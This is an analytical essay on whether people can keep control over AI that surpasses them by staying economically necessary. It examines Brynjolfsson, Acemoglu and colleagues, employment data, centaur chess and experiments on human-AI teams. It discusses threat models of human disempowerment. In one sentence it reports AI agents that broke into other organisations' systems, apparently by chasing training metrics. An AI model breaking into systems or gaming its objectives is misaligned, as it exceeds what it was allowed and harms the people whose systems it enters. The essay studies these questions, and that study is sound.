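# Can people stay in control by complementing AI that surpasses them?

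## The argument that people keep power by staying necessary

Many AI safety researchers fear that people will lose control to AI systems more capable than they are. Some economists and computer scientists answer that people can keep power without being the most capable. They argue that if developers build AI to extend what people do, production will still depend on people, who can therefore insist on a share of the proceeds and a say in decisions. The best-known version of this argument from complementarity is in *The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022).

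In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that does well across a wide range of tasks.) If developers build autonomous AI systems that are much better than people at those things and have goals that conflict with human goals, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo finds this argument plausible but warns that it relies on several vague concepts.

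An economist can accept these claims about capability and still doubt the conclusion, because the more capable party often needs the less capable one. A surgeon may know more than her anaesthetist about every branch of medicine, including anaesthesia, but she still needs him to look after the patient while she operates, so the hospital pays him accordingly and listens when he objects to the rota. The complementarity argument is that people would keep power in the same way, because AI that surpasses them would still need them.

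### The terms

A complement is an input that makes another input more valuable. A bulldozer complements its driver, since an employer will pay far more for an hour of digging with a bulldozer than with a shovel. A substitute can take another input's place, so human cashiers can earn less as robot cashiers get cheaper.

Automation moves a task from a person to a machine, as when a bank lets software approve small loans. Augmentation uses a machine to help a person do more, or do something new, while the person still does the task. For example, software can highlight faint shadows for a radiologist who makes her own diagnosis. Automation can also complement a worker, though people often equate it with substitution. A spreadsheet automates an accountant's arithmetic and makes the rest of the accountant's work worth more.

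Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write ten reports or twenty letters, and a person can write one report or four letters. The AI has an absolute advantage in both, because it produces more of either per hour. But the AI gives up half a report for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a quarter of one, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't determine how much the person earns.

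### An old partnership

The hope that people and computers would work as partners is much older than the present debate. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported that he had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that machines would do that work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

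Licklider distinguished this from an arrangement already common in 1960, in which human operators were necessary but were not partners. Engineers had tried to automate a system completely and kept operators for whatever was left.

He also expected the partnership to end. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then believed only it could do, and that the close collaboration before then might last ten years or 500. A temporary partnership does not settle who controls what afterwards, unless people have secured their position by other means in the meantime.

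### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's title refers to Alan Turing's test of 1950, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have treated imitation as the goal of their field ever since, and that it has a drawback they seldom consider. A machine that can do what a worker does is a substitute for that worker. The worker then has little bargaining power, because the employer loses little if the worker leaves, and most of the gains go to whoever owns or designed the machine.

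Brynjolfsson accepts that automation makes a society richer and that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. He objects that the recipients would be unable to defend the arrangement. Their incomes would depend on the decisions of those who control the technology, and concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. The trap is the resulting equilibrium, in which people without power have no way to improve their position. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the compensation. A generous basic income would therefore not answer his worry, because somebody else could always take it away.

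On this account, people are protected by what they know. Most economically valuable knowledge has historically been in people's heads, and no one can hold more than a small fraction of what even a medium-sized business needs, so firms had to spread knowledge and decisions over many people. A person's know-how is also inalienable, meaning that no contract can transfer its ownership. Brynjolfsson connects this to the theory of incomplete contracts. Because no contract can cover every contingency, the parties have to bargain when something unforeseen happens, and each party's bargaining strength depends on what the others would lose without it. Someone who controls an indispensable asset can therefore get a higher income and a say in how the business runs. Once knowledge moves into a database or a trained model, the owner of that database or model can copy the knowledge, sell it and concentrate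 it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this into a formal model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party decides how much effort to invest before they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds to every grouping that could form. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the return on a manager's effort by a factor λ. If the managers own their cafés, they lose that multiplier, but each could carry on alone and keep a fraction α of the return that the same effort would bring in partnership with headquarters.

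The Shapley rule gives a weight of 1/6 to the pairing of manager and headquarters and 1/2 to the manager alone. A manager's incentive to invest therefore includes λ/6 under central ownership, against 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership is sure to produce the larger total whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager going it alone could keep a fifth of the return, a coordination gain of 60 per cent marks the threshold.

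This result does not hold when the managers' knowledge is inalienable. Even if headquarters owns both sets of ovens, when it is paired with one manager the other café is useless, because nobody present knows how to run it. The multiplier λ then drops out while the manager's fallback remains, so local ownership always produces more. AI that can write down what the managers know restores λ. The model also limits how many cafés headquarters can keep track of at once, and AI raises that limit too.

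Taking decisions away from the café manager can raise total output, which makes the result harder to resist than a story about greedy owners. The evidence so far is suggestive at best. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples, and Walmart moved decisions about stock from its store managers to its head office. Both cases show that computers can take discretion away from local managers, but they long predate current AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that work against centralization. People may stay better at handling rare cases and reading faces, though they concede that this fits poorly with the assumption of AI that can do all human cognitive work. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people would hold even against such AI, but keeping those laws in force would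 require the political power that the argument is meant to protect.

### Daedalus and the bookstore

Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation creates more value than automation. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job Greeks did at the time, such as herding sheep, making pots and chanting over the sick. Labour productivity would have soared and the Greeks could have lived at leisure. But they would have gained only more of the same goods and services, and they would have kept dying of the same diseases. Most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist then, and making them required new tasks. Brynjolfsson notes that about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

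This is a good argument for inventing new things, but a weaker one for thinking that people will be needed to make them. The thought experiment simply assumes that Daedalus's machines can do only the tasks of ancient Greece. If they could also develop vaccines, the Greeks would be healthy but still have no work to do. Brynjolfsson's diagram places the tasks that machines could automate inside the tasks that people can do, and those inside a much larger area of new tasks that people can do with the help of machines. It has no area for new tasks that machines can do alone. Yet one of his examples of what machines add is DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, and he quotes a computer scientist who attributes its superiority to its not having learned from humans.

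Brynjolfsson's historical evidence is stronger. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, yet the number of pilots rose because demand for flying grew even faster. He warns, however, that the pattern may not continue. He also cites his own 2018 work on 950 occupations, which found none in which machine learning could do every task, but that is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026.

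The essay's modern counterpart to Daedalus is Jeff Bezos. His company, Amazon, combined people and machines in a new kind of shop, with a vastly larger selection, customer reviews and round-the-clock ordering. Putting robot cashiers into existing bookstores would have saved a little money. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and finds it unclear whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse augment the workers or the other way around. Gonçalves makes a similar point about nineteenth-century knitting frames, which augmented the operator and took away the livelihoods of several other craftsmen.

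Gonçalves concludes that the distinction between automation and augmentation is too vague to be very useful. That seems too strong, since whether a technology raises or lowers the value of a given person's work has a definite answer. But his examples weaken the bookstore story. Amazon most plainly augmented its customers, and a technology can create enormous value by augmenting some people while leaving the workers who deliver that value easy to replace.

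### Why automation attracts more effort

Brynjolfsson holds that markets left alone will automate too much, because those who automate do not bear all the losses of displaced workers and their communities. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds another such loss with a model in which workers are also customers, so each firm that lays people off reduces the revenue of every other firm. In this model, automating is still each firm's best move whatever the others do, and a basic income does not change that incentive.

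Technologists and managers also have their own reasons to prefer automation. Copying a human ability is a convenient project for technologists because people can already do the task, which proves it is possible, and a professor can assign it to a graduate student without inventing a new goal. Managers see labour as the largest item in the budget. If they automate a single task, they don't have to redesign the business around the machine, and the saving is easy to measure.

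Tax policy favours AI that replaces workers over AI that augments them. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit. One augments and employs a thousand workers, while the other employs nobody. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the first also owes payroll tax and its staff pay tax on their wages, so the venture without workers contributes far less to the treasury. The example is a little unfair, because the first venture generates wages on top of its profit, and some of the extra tax is just tax on that extra income. The real distortion is in the tax rates. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Investors could also defer the tax on their gains, and their heirs could escape it altogether.

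Brynjolfsson wants to change these incentives rather than slow technology down. He would tax labour no more heavily than capital, and perhaps more lightly, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. He would have governments pay for or subsidise training, since a company that trains a worker may lose her to a competitor. Officials should not pick technologies, in his view, because they can rarely tell in advance which ones will augment people. He also wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for results that people could not achieve alone. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) develops this idea into "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI system working on a task together.

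The field may not have moved far. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) share the aim but still call it a minority position in October 2026, though they see a small but growing number of businesses adopting it. Their essay also shows a difficulty with Brynjolfsson's remedies. They want AI that reveals its intermediate steps so that people can change them, and to build it developers need detailed records of how professionals do their work. Companies are already gathering such records, often to automate the same work. The data that make AI a better partner therefore also move knowledge out of people's heads, where Brynjolfsson thinks it protects them.

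### The argument in five premises

As an answer to the second species argument, the case for complementarity needs all of the following.

1. Developers, firms and governments can steer AI towards complementing people.
2. People who work with such AI improve on what the AI does alone.
3. Their contribution is scarce enough that someone will pay for it.
4. People whose contribution others need keep bargaining power and a political voice.
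5. Bargaining power and a political voice amount to human control of AI.

Premise 1 has support beyond Brynjolfsson, notably from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's history of technology, *Power and Progress*. Advocates of premise 2 often cite centaur chess, in which a person and a chess engine play as one side. Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because a person's contribution may be worth less than the cost of involving her, or millions of others may be able to match it for less money. Premise 4 extends the theory of incomplete contracts from the workplace to politics, and Brynjolfsson offers much less argument for that step than for the economics.

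Premise 5 does not come from Brynjolfsson, who writes about power between workers and owners. In the worst case he describes, a small number of people own the machines and decide what the machines do, whereas Ngo's argument ends with no human deciding. Someone could accept everything in *The Turing Trap* without having a view on whether owners can correct an AI system that pursues its own goals.

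Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, come closest to filling the gap. They warn that benchmarks built around replacing people could eventually disempower humanity, and they want evaluators to measure accuracy, speed, and whether people who work with an AI system keep a sense of control. But they cite other work for the link between replacement and disempowerment without arguing for it at length, and users may feel in control when they are not.

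Bargaining power is the ability to get a share or a say because others lose something if you withdraw. Control of AI is the ability to decide or correct what AI systems, or the institutions they run, do. A dockworkers' union that can close a port has a lot of bargaining power, and can use it to win higher pay, shorter shifts and perhaps a veto over new cranes. But its members still can't see what is in the containers, so they can't tell which shipments should be stopped.

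## Whether AI can be steered towards helping workers

Premise 1 is that developers, firms and governments can steer AI towards complementing people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give the fullest historical defence of this premise in *Power and Progress* (2023), arguing that societies choose which technologies to build and how to use them. They also argue that productivity gains do not spread automatically, and their evidence for that poses a problem for premise 4.

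### Cathedrals and cotton mills

Better farming and building methods made medieval Europe richer, but elites took almost all of the gains. MIT News, in *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), gives the book's example of England, where peasants became no wealthier between 1100 and 1300, while Canterbury Cathedral was being built, and life expectancy stayed at around 25 years. The lords needed these peasants to grow food, but many of them were serfs who could not lawfully leave the manor, and bargaining power depends on being able to withdraw one's labour.

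The textile workers of the Industrial Revolution could leave, but employers could easily replace them. Mechanical spinning at first helped handloom weavers, because all the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand. Then factories mechanised weaving too. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. The mills still needed workers, but mostly people with nimble fingers who could tolerate discomfort, and children and unmarried women did this work for low pay. Johnson says that workers struggled for 100 years to get any share of the gains from textiles and railways.

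British wages eventually rose. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new tasks, such as railway and clerical jobs, and countervailing power, meaning unions and elections that let workers push back against employers. The United States had both in the three decades after the Second World War, when the economy grew fast and the gains spread widely.

Premise 4 is therefore too simple. Workers can be indispensable as a group and still powerless for generations if they cannot leave or if many others can do the same job. The complementarity argument also relies on the right kind of technology to keep people powerful, whereas in *Power and Progress* people must already have power to get that technology. Both can be true, but then voters and unions have to steer AI before it weakens them.

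The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, objects that the book's examples do not show out-of-touch technologists hurting workers by inventing the wrong things. He seems right about the Middle Ages. The farming methods were sound, but peasants stayed poor because of who held the land and who could command labour. This weakens premise 1, though not the warning about unshared gains. If institutions mattered more than design, redesigning AI will do less for workers than Acemoglu and Johnson hope.

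Acemoglu and Johnson's case about design is stronger for recent technology. Acemoglu calls automation "so-so" when it replaces workers without making production much more efficient. At a supermarket self-checkout, customers do the cashier's work and the savings go to shareholders. Groceries get hardly any cheaper, so shoppers have little extra to spend on things that other people make. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to aim for "machine usefulness" instead. AI could, for example, extend what home health-care workers can do. A firm hires more people when an additional worker would add more to its output, and such a tool raises what each worker adds.

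### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and Johnson's 2026 paper with the labour economist David Autor defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. To show how hard this definition is to meet, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for people who maintain airliners, a job with median pay of $79,000 in the United States in 2024.

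With the Aviation Maintenance Automator, an untrained person wears a hard-hat camera and gets instructions on which screw to turn. The airline still employs somebody, but it has no reason to pay a certified mechanic's wage. With the AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant, a trained mechanic uploads photographs and diagnostic data and gets advice on what to test. This lets her take on harder repairs, but it also lets a novice do work that used to go to veterans. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that job yet, so the newcomers do not undercut anyone.

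The three tools illustrate a longer classification, which Acemoglu and colleagues explain mostly through electricians.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
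| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen sensor that spares the patient a lab test | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic and ethernet networks | Up | Yes |

A better cable stripper is not clearly good for electricians. If it lets them all work twice as fast but builders want only a little more cabling, the price of an installation may fall so far that electricians earn less. Expertise commands high pay only when it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards protect children's lives and earn about $40,000 a year, while air traffic controllers earn about $145,000, chiefly because training one takes years.

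New tasks pass this test because they require expertise that few people have yet. But the category is less safe than the table suggests. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, many of them in new occupations such as warehouse picker, but almost anyone could learn them and the pay was low. After 1980, much of the new work in the United States was professional, technical or managerial, so it did little for the clerks and factory workers who had lost their jobs to automation. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the people Liftoff trains will become incumbents themselves, and may resent a second version that trains their competitors faster. They also assume that the new tasks will go to people rather than to AI.

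They also describe several real tools, though the evidence that these help workers is mostly thin. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but nobody has data on wages. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform. Its couriers have to telephone customers to get into locked buildings, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turns their text into speech and the customer's speech into text. These couriers' reviews then caught up with those of other couriers, and their performance later surpassed that of the others. But the chatbot helped them do an existing job rather than a new one, so it is not a new-task technology in the table's sense.

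### Why firms might avoid tools that make them money

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that profit-seeking firms may not want pro-worker tools even when the tools raise output, because managers care about the owners' share as well as the total. Suppose a company has a hit product that only its own staff know how to make. The staff can then earn more than they would elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Managers can raise profits by automating the work, even if the process becomes less efficient, as long as the rents they recover exceed the loss. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at high-rent tasks.

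This is a serious problem for premise 4 because bargaining power gives employers a reason to get rid of the workers who have it. A union dispute can have the same effect, since pro-worker AI would make the union's members harder to replace.

Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. Leading AI firms have built their business on selling automation software, and start-ups build what those firms will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in which the field's highest goal is to build machines that are better than people at everything. They concede that no authoritative estimates show how much AI investment goes into automation. In the Brookings Institution version, they write that these failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment",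 which fits the evidence better.

### Nine policies

Four of their nine proposals would change the technology itself. Governments would hire AI experts, fund research on collaboration, offer prizes, and use their spending on health care and education to demand tools that support nurses and teachers. Congress used similar leverage in 2009, when it passed incentives and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About one US hospital in ten had them at the time, and within a decade nearly all did. This shows that a government can get a technology adopted, but not that it can choose one that raises the value of people's work.

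The other five would change incentives. Governments would tax labour and machines more evenly, as Brynjolfsson also proposes, enforce competition law, and give workers a voice in how firms deploy AI. They would also give workers rights over the expertise that firms use as training data, and relax licensing rules so that, for example, nurses with AI could do more of what doctors do. The training-data proposal would help most with Brynjolfsson's worry about knowledge leaving people's heads. Relaxing licensing rules would remove protection from workers who hold licences, and the economist Joshua Gans remarks that a doctor would be unlikely to call it pro-worker.

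People also disagree about who should steer AI. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu argues that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction, not experts alone. Gans agrees that people in AI labs choose the goals models learn, and so impose their preferences on everyone else. But he opposes Acemoglu's idea of confining AI to safe domains, because he thinks it would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. They also discuss AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Acemoglu suspects that these agents were following training metrics that could not fully capture what their developers wanted. If so, a developer who sincerely tries to build AI that helps workers could fail for the same reason.

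### Is there such a thing as pro-worker AI?

Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI, which is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people makes it less valuable. He compares this to education. Literacy paid well when few people could read, and the premium shrank once schools taught everyone, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. The paradox is a good objection to the policy. It also creates a dilemma for the complementarity argument, because the tools that spread ability most widely also make each worker easier to replace.

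Gans, with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, has made the related point that automating one group's skill can augment another group. Ride-hailing apps did this by making it unnecessary to know a city's streets. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. (They describe the rise as around 60 per cent, but these figures imply 170.) Over the same period, the drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average. Many of the new drivers presumably preferred driving to their alternatives, so the apps may well have done more good than harm, although they did nothing for drivers' bargaining power.

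Karthik Tadepalli (2026) makes the most sweeping objection in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, arguing that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy rather than on the AI. When a technology makes something cheaper, people may or may not buy so much more of it that producers need more workers. Fertiliser makes food cheaper without automating any of a farmer's tasks, but people do not eat much more as a result, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of the bank teller's job, yet tellers gained because demand for branches grew. The iPhone was not an attempt to imitate tellers, but it brought mobile banking, so customers stopped visiting branches and teller jobs disappeared.

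The iPhone example is less damaging than it looks. A banking app gives the teller's work to the customer, just as a self-checkout gives them the cashier's, so Acemoglu would probably classify it as automation. But the phone's designers weren't thinking about tellers, and an official reviewing the design in 2007 wouldn't have been either. Tadepalli concludes that governments cannot certify a tool as pro-worker. His example is the US patent office's search tool. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively count it as pro-worker because it frees examiners for harder judgements, but the office could use the saved time to employ fewer examiners.

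Acemoglu and colleagues nearly concede this. They compare an AI assistant that coaches low-paid cleaners with the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guess that the two are technically much alike. The difference, they write, is "intention rather than technology". If so, steering is still possible, but it has to happen in the workplace rather than the laboratory. A tax change or a stronger union can influence how an employer uses a tool, whatever its designer intended. Tadepalli accepts that most of the incentive policies are coherent and only wants to call them redistribution. But these policies need continuing political support, whereas under the complementarity argument people's usefulness was supposed to protect them.

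### What has happened to young workers

There is now some evidence on whether the way people use AI affects jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records to track between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. In the August 2026 version, with data to June, they find no economy-wide job losses from AI. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 per cent.

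Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

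Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate substitution from complementarity using an index from the AI company Anthropic, which sorts requests to its model Claude by whether they automate a task or help the user with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Occupations with the most complementary use were among the fastest-growing for young workers when the team used the index's March 2025 data, but results with later releases were mixed.

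None of this establishes cause, as the team stresses. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation also halves the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed, from about 18 points to 9. If the pattern is causal, it supports the view that use matters more than design, because both sides of the comparison involve the same model.

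They suggest this happens because AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. That would protect today's experienced workers, as Brynjolfsson's theory predicts. But people acquire tacit knowledge by starting as juniors, and firms are hiring fewer juniors.

### Whether fallible AI needs a partner

Acemoglu and colleagues give another reason to think that steering can work, which is that AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation. An automated system has to be almost flawless, since nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that sometimes glitches. A stethoscope is useful despite being far from infallible, because the doctor using it supplies the judgement.

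Acemoglu develops the point in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay of July 2026 that Huxiu republished in Chinese. People learn from a few examples, from experiment and from each other, while AI finds patterns in very large amounts of data, so he thinks it makes more sense to combine the two than to have one imitate the other. He also warns that the last stretch of automation is the hardest. He has dictated his work since 1997, when the Dragon speech-recognition program was already about 95 per cent accurate. Its makers later claimed 99 per cent, but one wrong word can still reverse the meaning of a sentence, so he has to proofread every email.

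Two years earlier he had estimated that AI would replace no more than 5 per cent of human work within ten years. He reckoned that AI would be able to automate about a fifth of the work in the US economy, and that firms would automate a quarter of that. In the essay he acknowledges that models have since improved much faster than he expected, but he still sees few applications that transform production.

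The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests the claim about fallibility fairly directly. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects, though a score from 2025 is a poor guide to current models.

An agent does not have to be flawless to take work from freelancers. Suppose an AI does 40 per cent of projects well enough, a project costs $500 from a freelancer and $20 from the AI, and the client can reliably judge the result for $50. If the client always tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only when it fails, the average cost per project is $370, and freelancers lose 40 per cent of the work even though the AI fails at most projects. Acemoglu and colleagues' claim holds for surgery and aircraft maintenance, where mistakes are dangerous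 or hard to spot, but not for work that a client can inspect and throw away.

Even for the dangerous work, the claim may not hold permanently. A mechanic standing next to the aircraft can catch AI mistakes that she would not make herself, but this reason for keeping her gets weaker as the AI makes fewer of them.

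## Whether a person still improves the result: chess and other tests

A person can do much better with an AI system than without it and still make the system's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69 per cent of the time.

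Premise 2 depends on synergy, which means the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI is already better than the person, evidence that it helps people is no use to an employer deciding whether to keep them.

### Freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Kasparov (2010) describes playing with computers as partners instead, in "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". Between 2005 and 2008, a company in Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use engines (chess programs) as much as they liked. At a 2005 event, centaurs (teams of humans and computers) beat the strongest machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov's verdict on the event, that human strategy combined with a computer's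 tactics was "overwhelming". The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in *Average Is Over* (2013) as a model for how people would work with machines in general.

Cowen had seen data from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who redid his analysis in 2013 in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Regan compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, centaurs took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100, where equal skill would have given them about half. But by the average size of their errors, centaurs did slightly worse than the engines. The engine performances that beat them came mostly from a series of test matches that allowed more thinking time than the freestyle events, which may explain some of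 the difference. People probably did add something in those years, though "overwhelming" is too strong.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) tested whether a weaker chess player can help a stronger one. It paired an engine with a model trained to imitate human players and found a lot of potential for synergy. The difficulty is recognising which partner to trust on a given move. Shoresh also trained a neural network to make that choice, and it did better than a chess expert despite having no chess expertise. So even if human ideas can improve an engine's play, a person may not be the best judge of when to use them.

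To find out which people were good at centaur chess, Krakowski and colleagues followed 112 tournament players through 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 games in which engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. In ordinary games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games that advantage almost vanished. A higher-rated engine didn't help either, probably because anyone could download a top engine free or for about $60. A good record of playing with engines did help, with one standard deviation adding 7.6 percentage points to the chance of winning a centaur game.

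That skill had no relation to ordinary chess skill in centaur games. In engine games the relation was negative, but this finding rests on 84 games and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Either way, the results cast some doubt on Brynjolfsson's view that people's knowledge protects them. The players had spent years learning chess, but once everyone had an engine, that knowledge hardly affected who won. The study also compares centaurs only with one another, so the successful ones might be improving the engine's moves or only spoiling fewer of them than other centaurs do.

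According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov observed that the human role shrank as engines improved, from supplying the strategy towards "quality control". In a Reddit comment reposted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that it was irresponsible of Cowen and Kasparov to encourage complacency, since engines were bound to keep improving until the human partner became a liability. Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. The chess figure is a guess, because the big freestyle tournaments had stopped and Gwern had no later results.

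### A championship with no winners

More recent results come from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and may consult engines. Its world championship is in effect a very slow centaur tournament. The 33rd final began in November 2022 and ended on 11 August 2025, after 136 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins were due to the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, so nobody won a game by playing better than an opponent. The ten players who gained these wins shared the title, and the other six missed out because they had drawn with Dronov.

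At this level, players with engines can no longer outplay each other. No unaided engine took part, so the result does not show whether these players could outplay one. The people may add nothing, or they may all add about the same amount. Chess may also be a draw whenever both sides avoid serious mistakes, in which case better moves would not change the score. Jon Edwards, an earlier champion, drew a game in which he says he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance one pawn by one square, a plan he believed no computer would find.

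The tournaments that Krakowski and colleagues studied show the same drift. Draws made up 39 per cent of ordinary games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games. To find out whether people still help, organisers would have to enter unaided engines on equally powerful hardware and see whether centaurs ever beat them. Researchers have rarely tried anything similar. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 recent lines of chess research in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* and found that only seven evaluated human–AI synergy, none of them with a language model.

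### Experiments on teams

Outside chess, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the person, the AI and the team on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The differences are given in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

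That average combines two very different situations. The team did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In a bird-identification task with the same design as the hotel-review one, people alone scored 81 per cent and the AI 73, and together they scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they covered.

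Combining people with AI worsened results when the task was to choose between fixed options, but improved them, with an effect size of 0.19, when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues saw it as a reason to recommend more work on generative AI.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the experiments used fairly simple classifiers and predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore began a new analysis of generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 of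 the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

So the change of technology did not produce synergy on average. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are older than those people use now. If newer models are further ahead of people, the split in the 2024 results suggests that teams will do even worse compared with the AI alone, unless people have become better at working with AI. However, teams did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

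### When it helps to overrule the AI

A better AI is harder to improve on because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A person checks every answer and corrects 40 of the mistakes, but she also sometimes overrules the AI when it was right. She improves the result only if she spoils fewer than 40 of the 900 right answers, or about 4.4 per cent.

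Now suppose the AI gets only 10 answers wrong. If she still catches 40 per cent of the mistakes, she corrects 4, and she breaks even if she spoils 4 of the 990 right answers, or 0.4 per cent. Her eye for mistakes is as good as before, but she has to be eleven times more careful about false alarms. In general, overruling the AI helps only if

share of errors caught × error rate > share of right answers spoiled × success rate.

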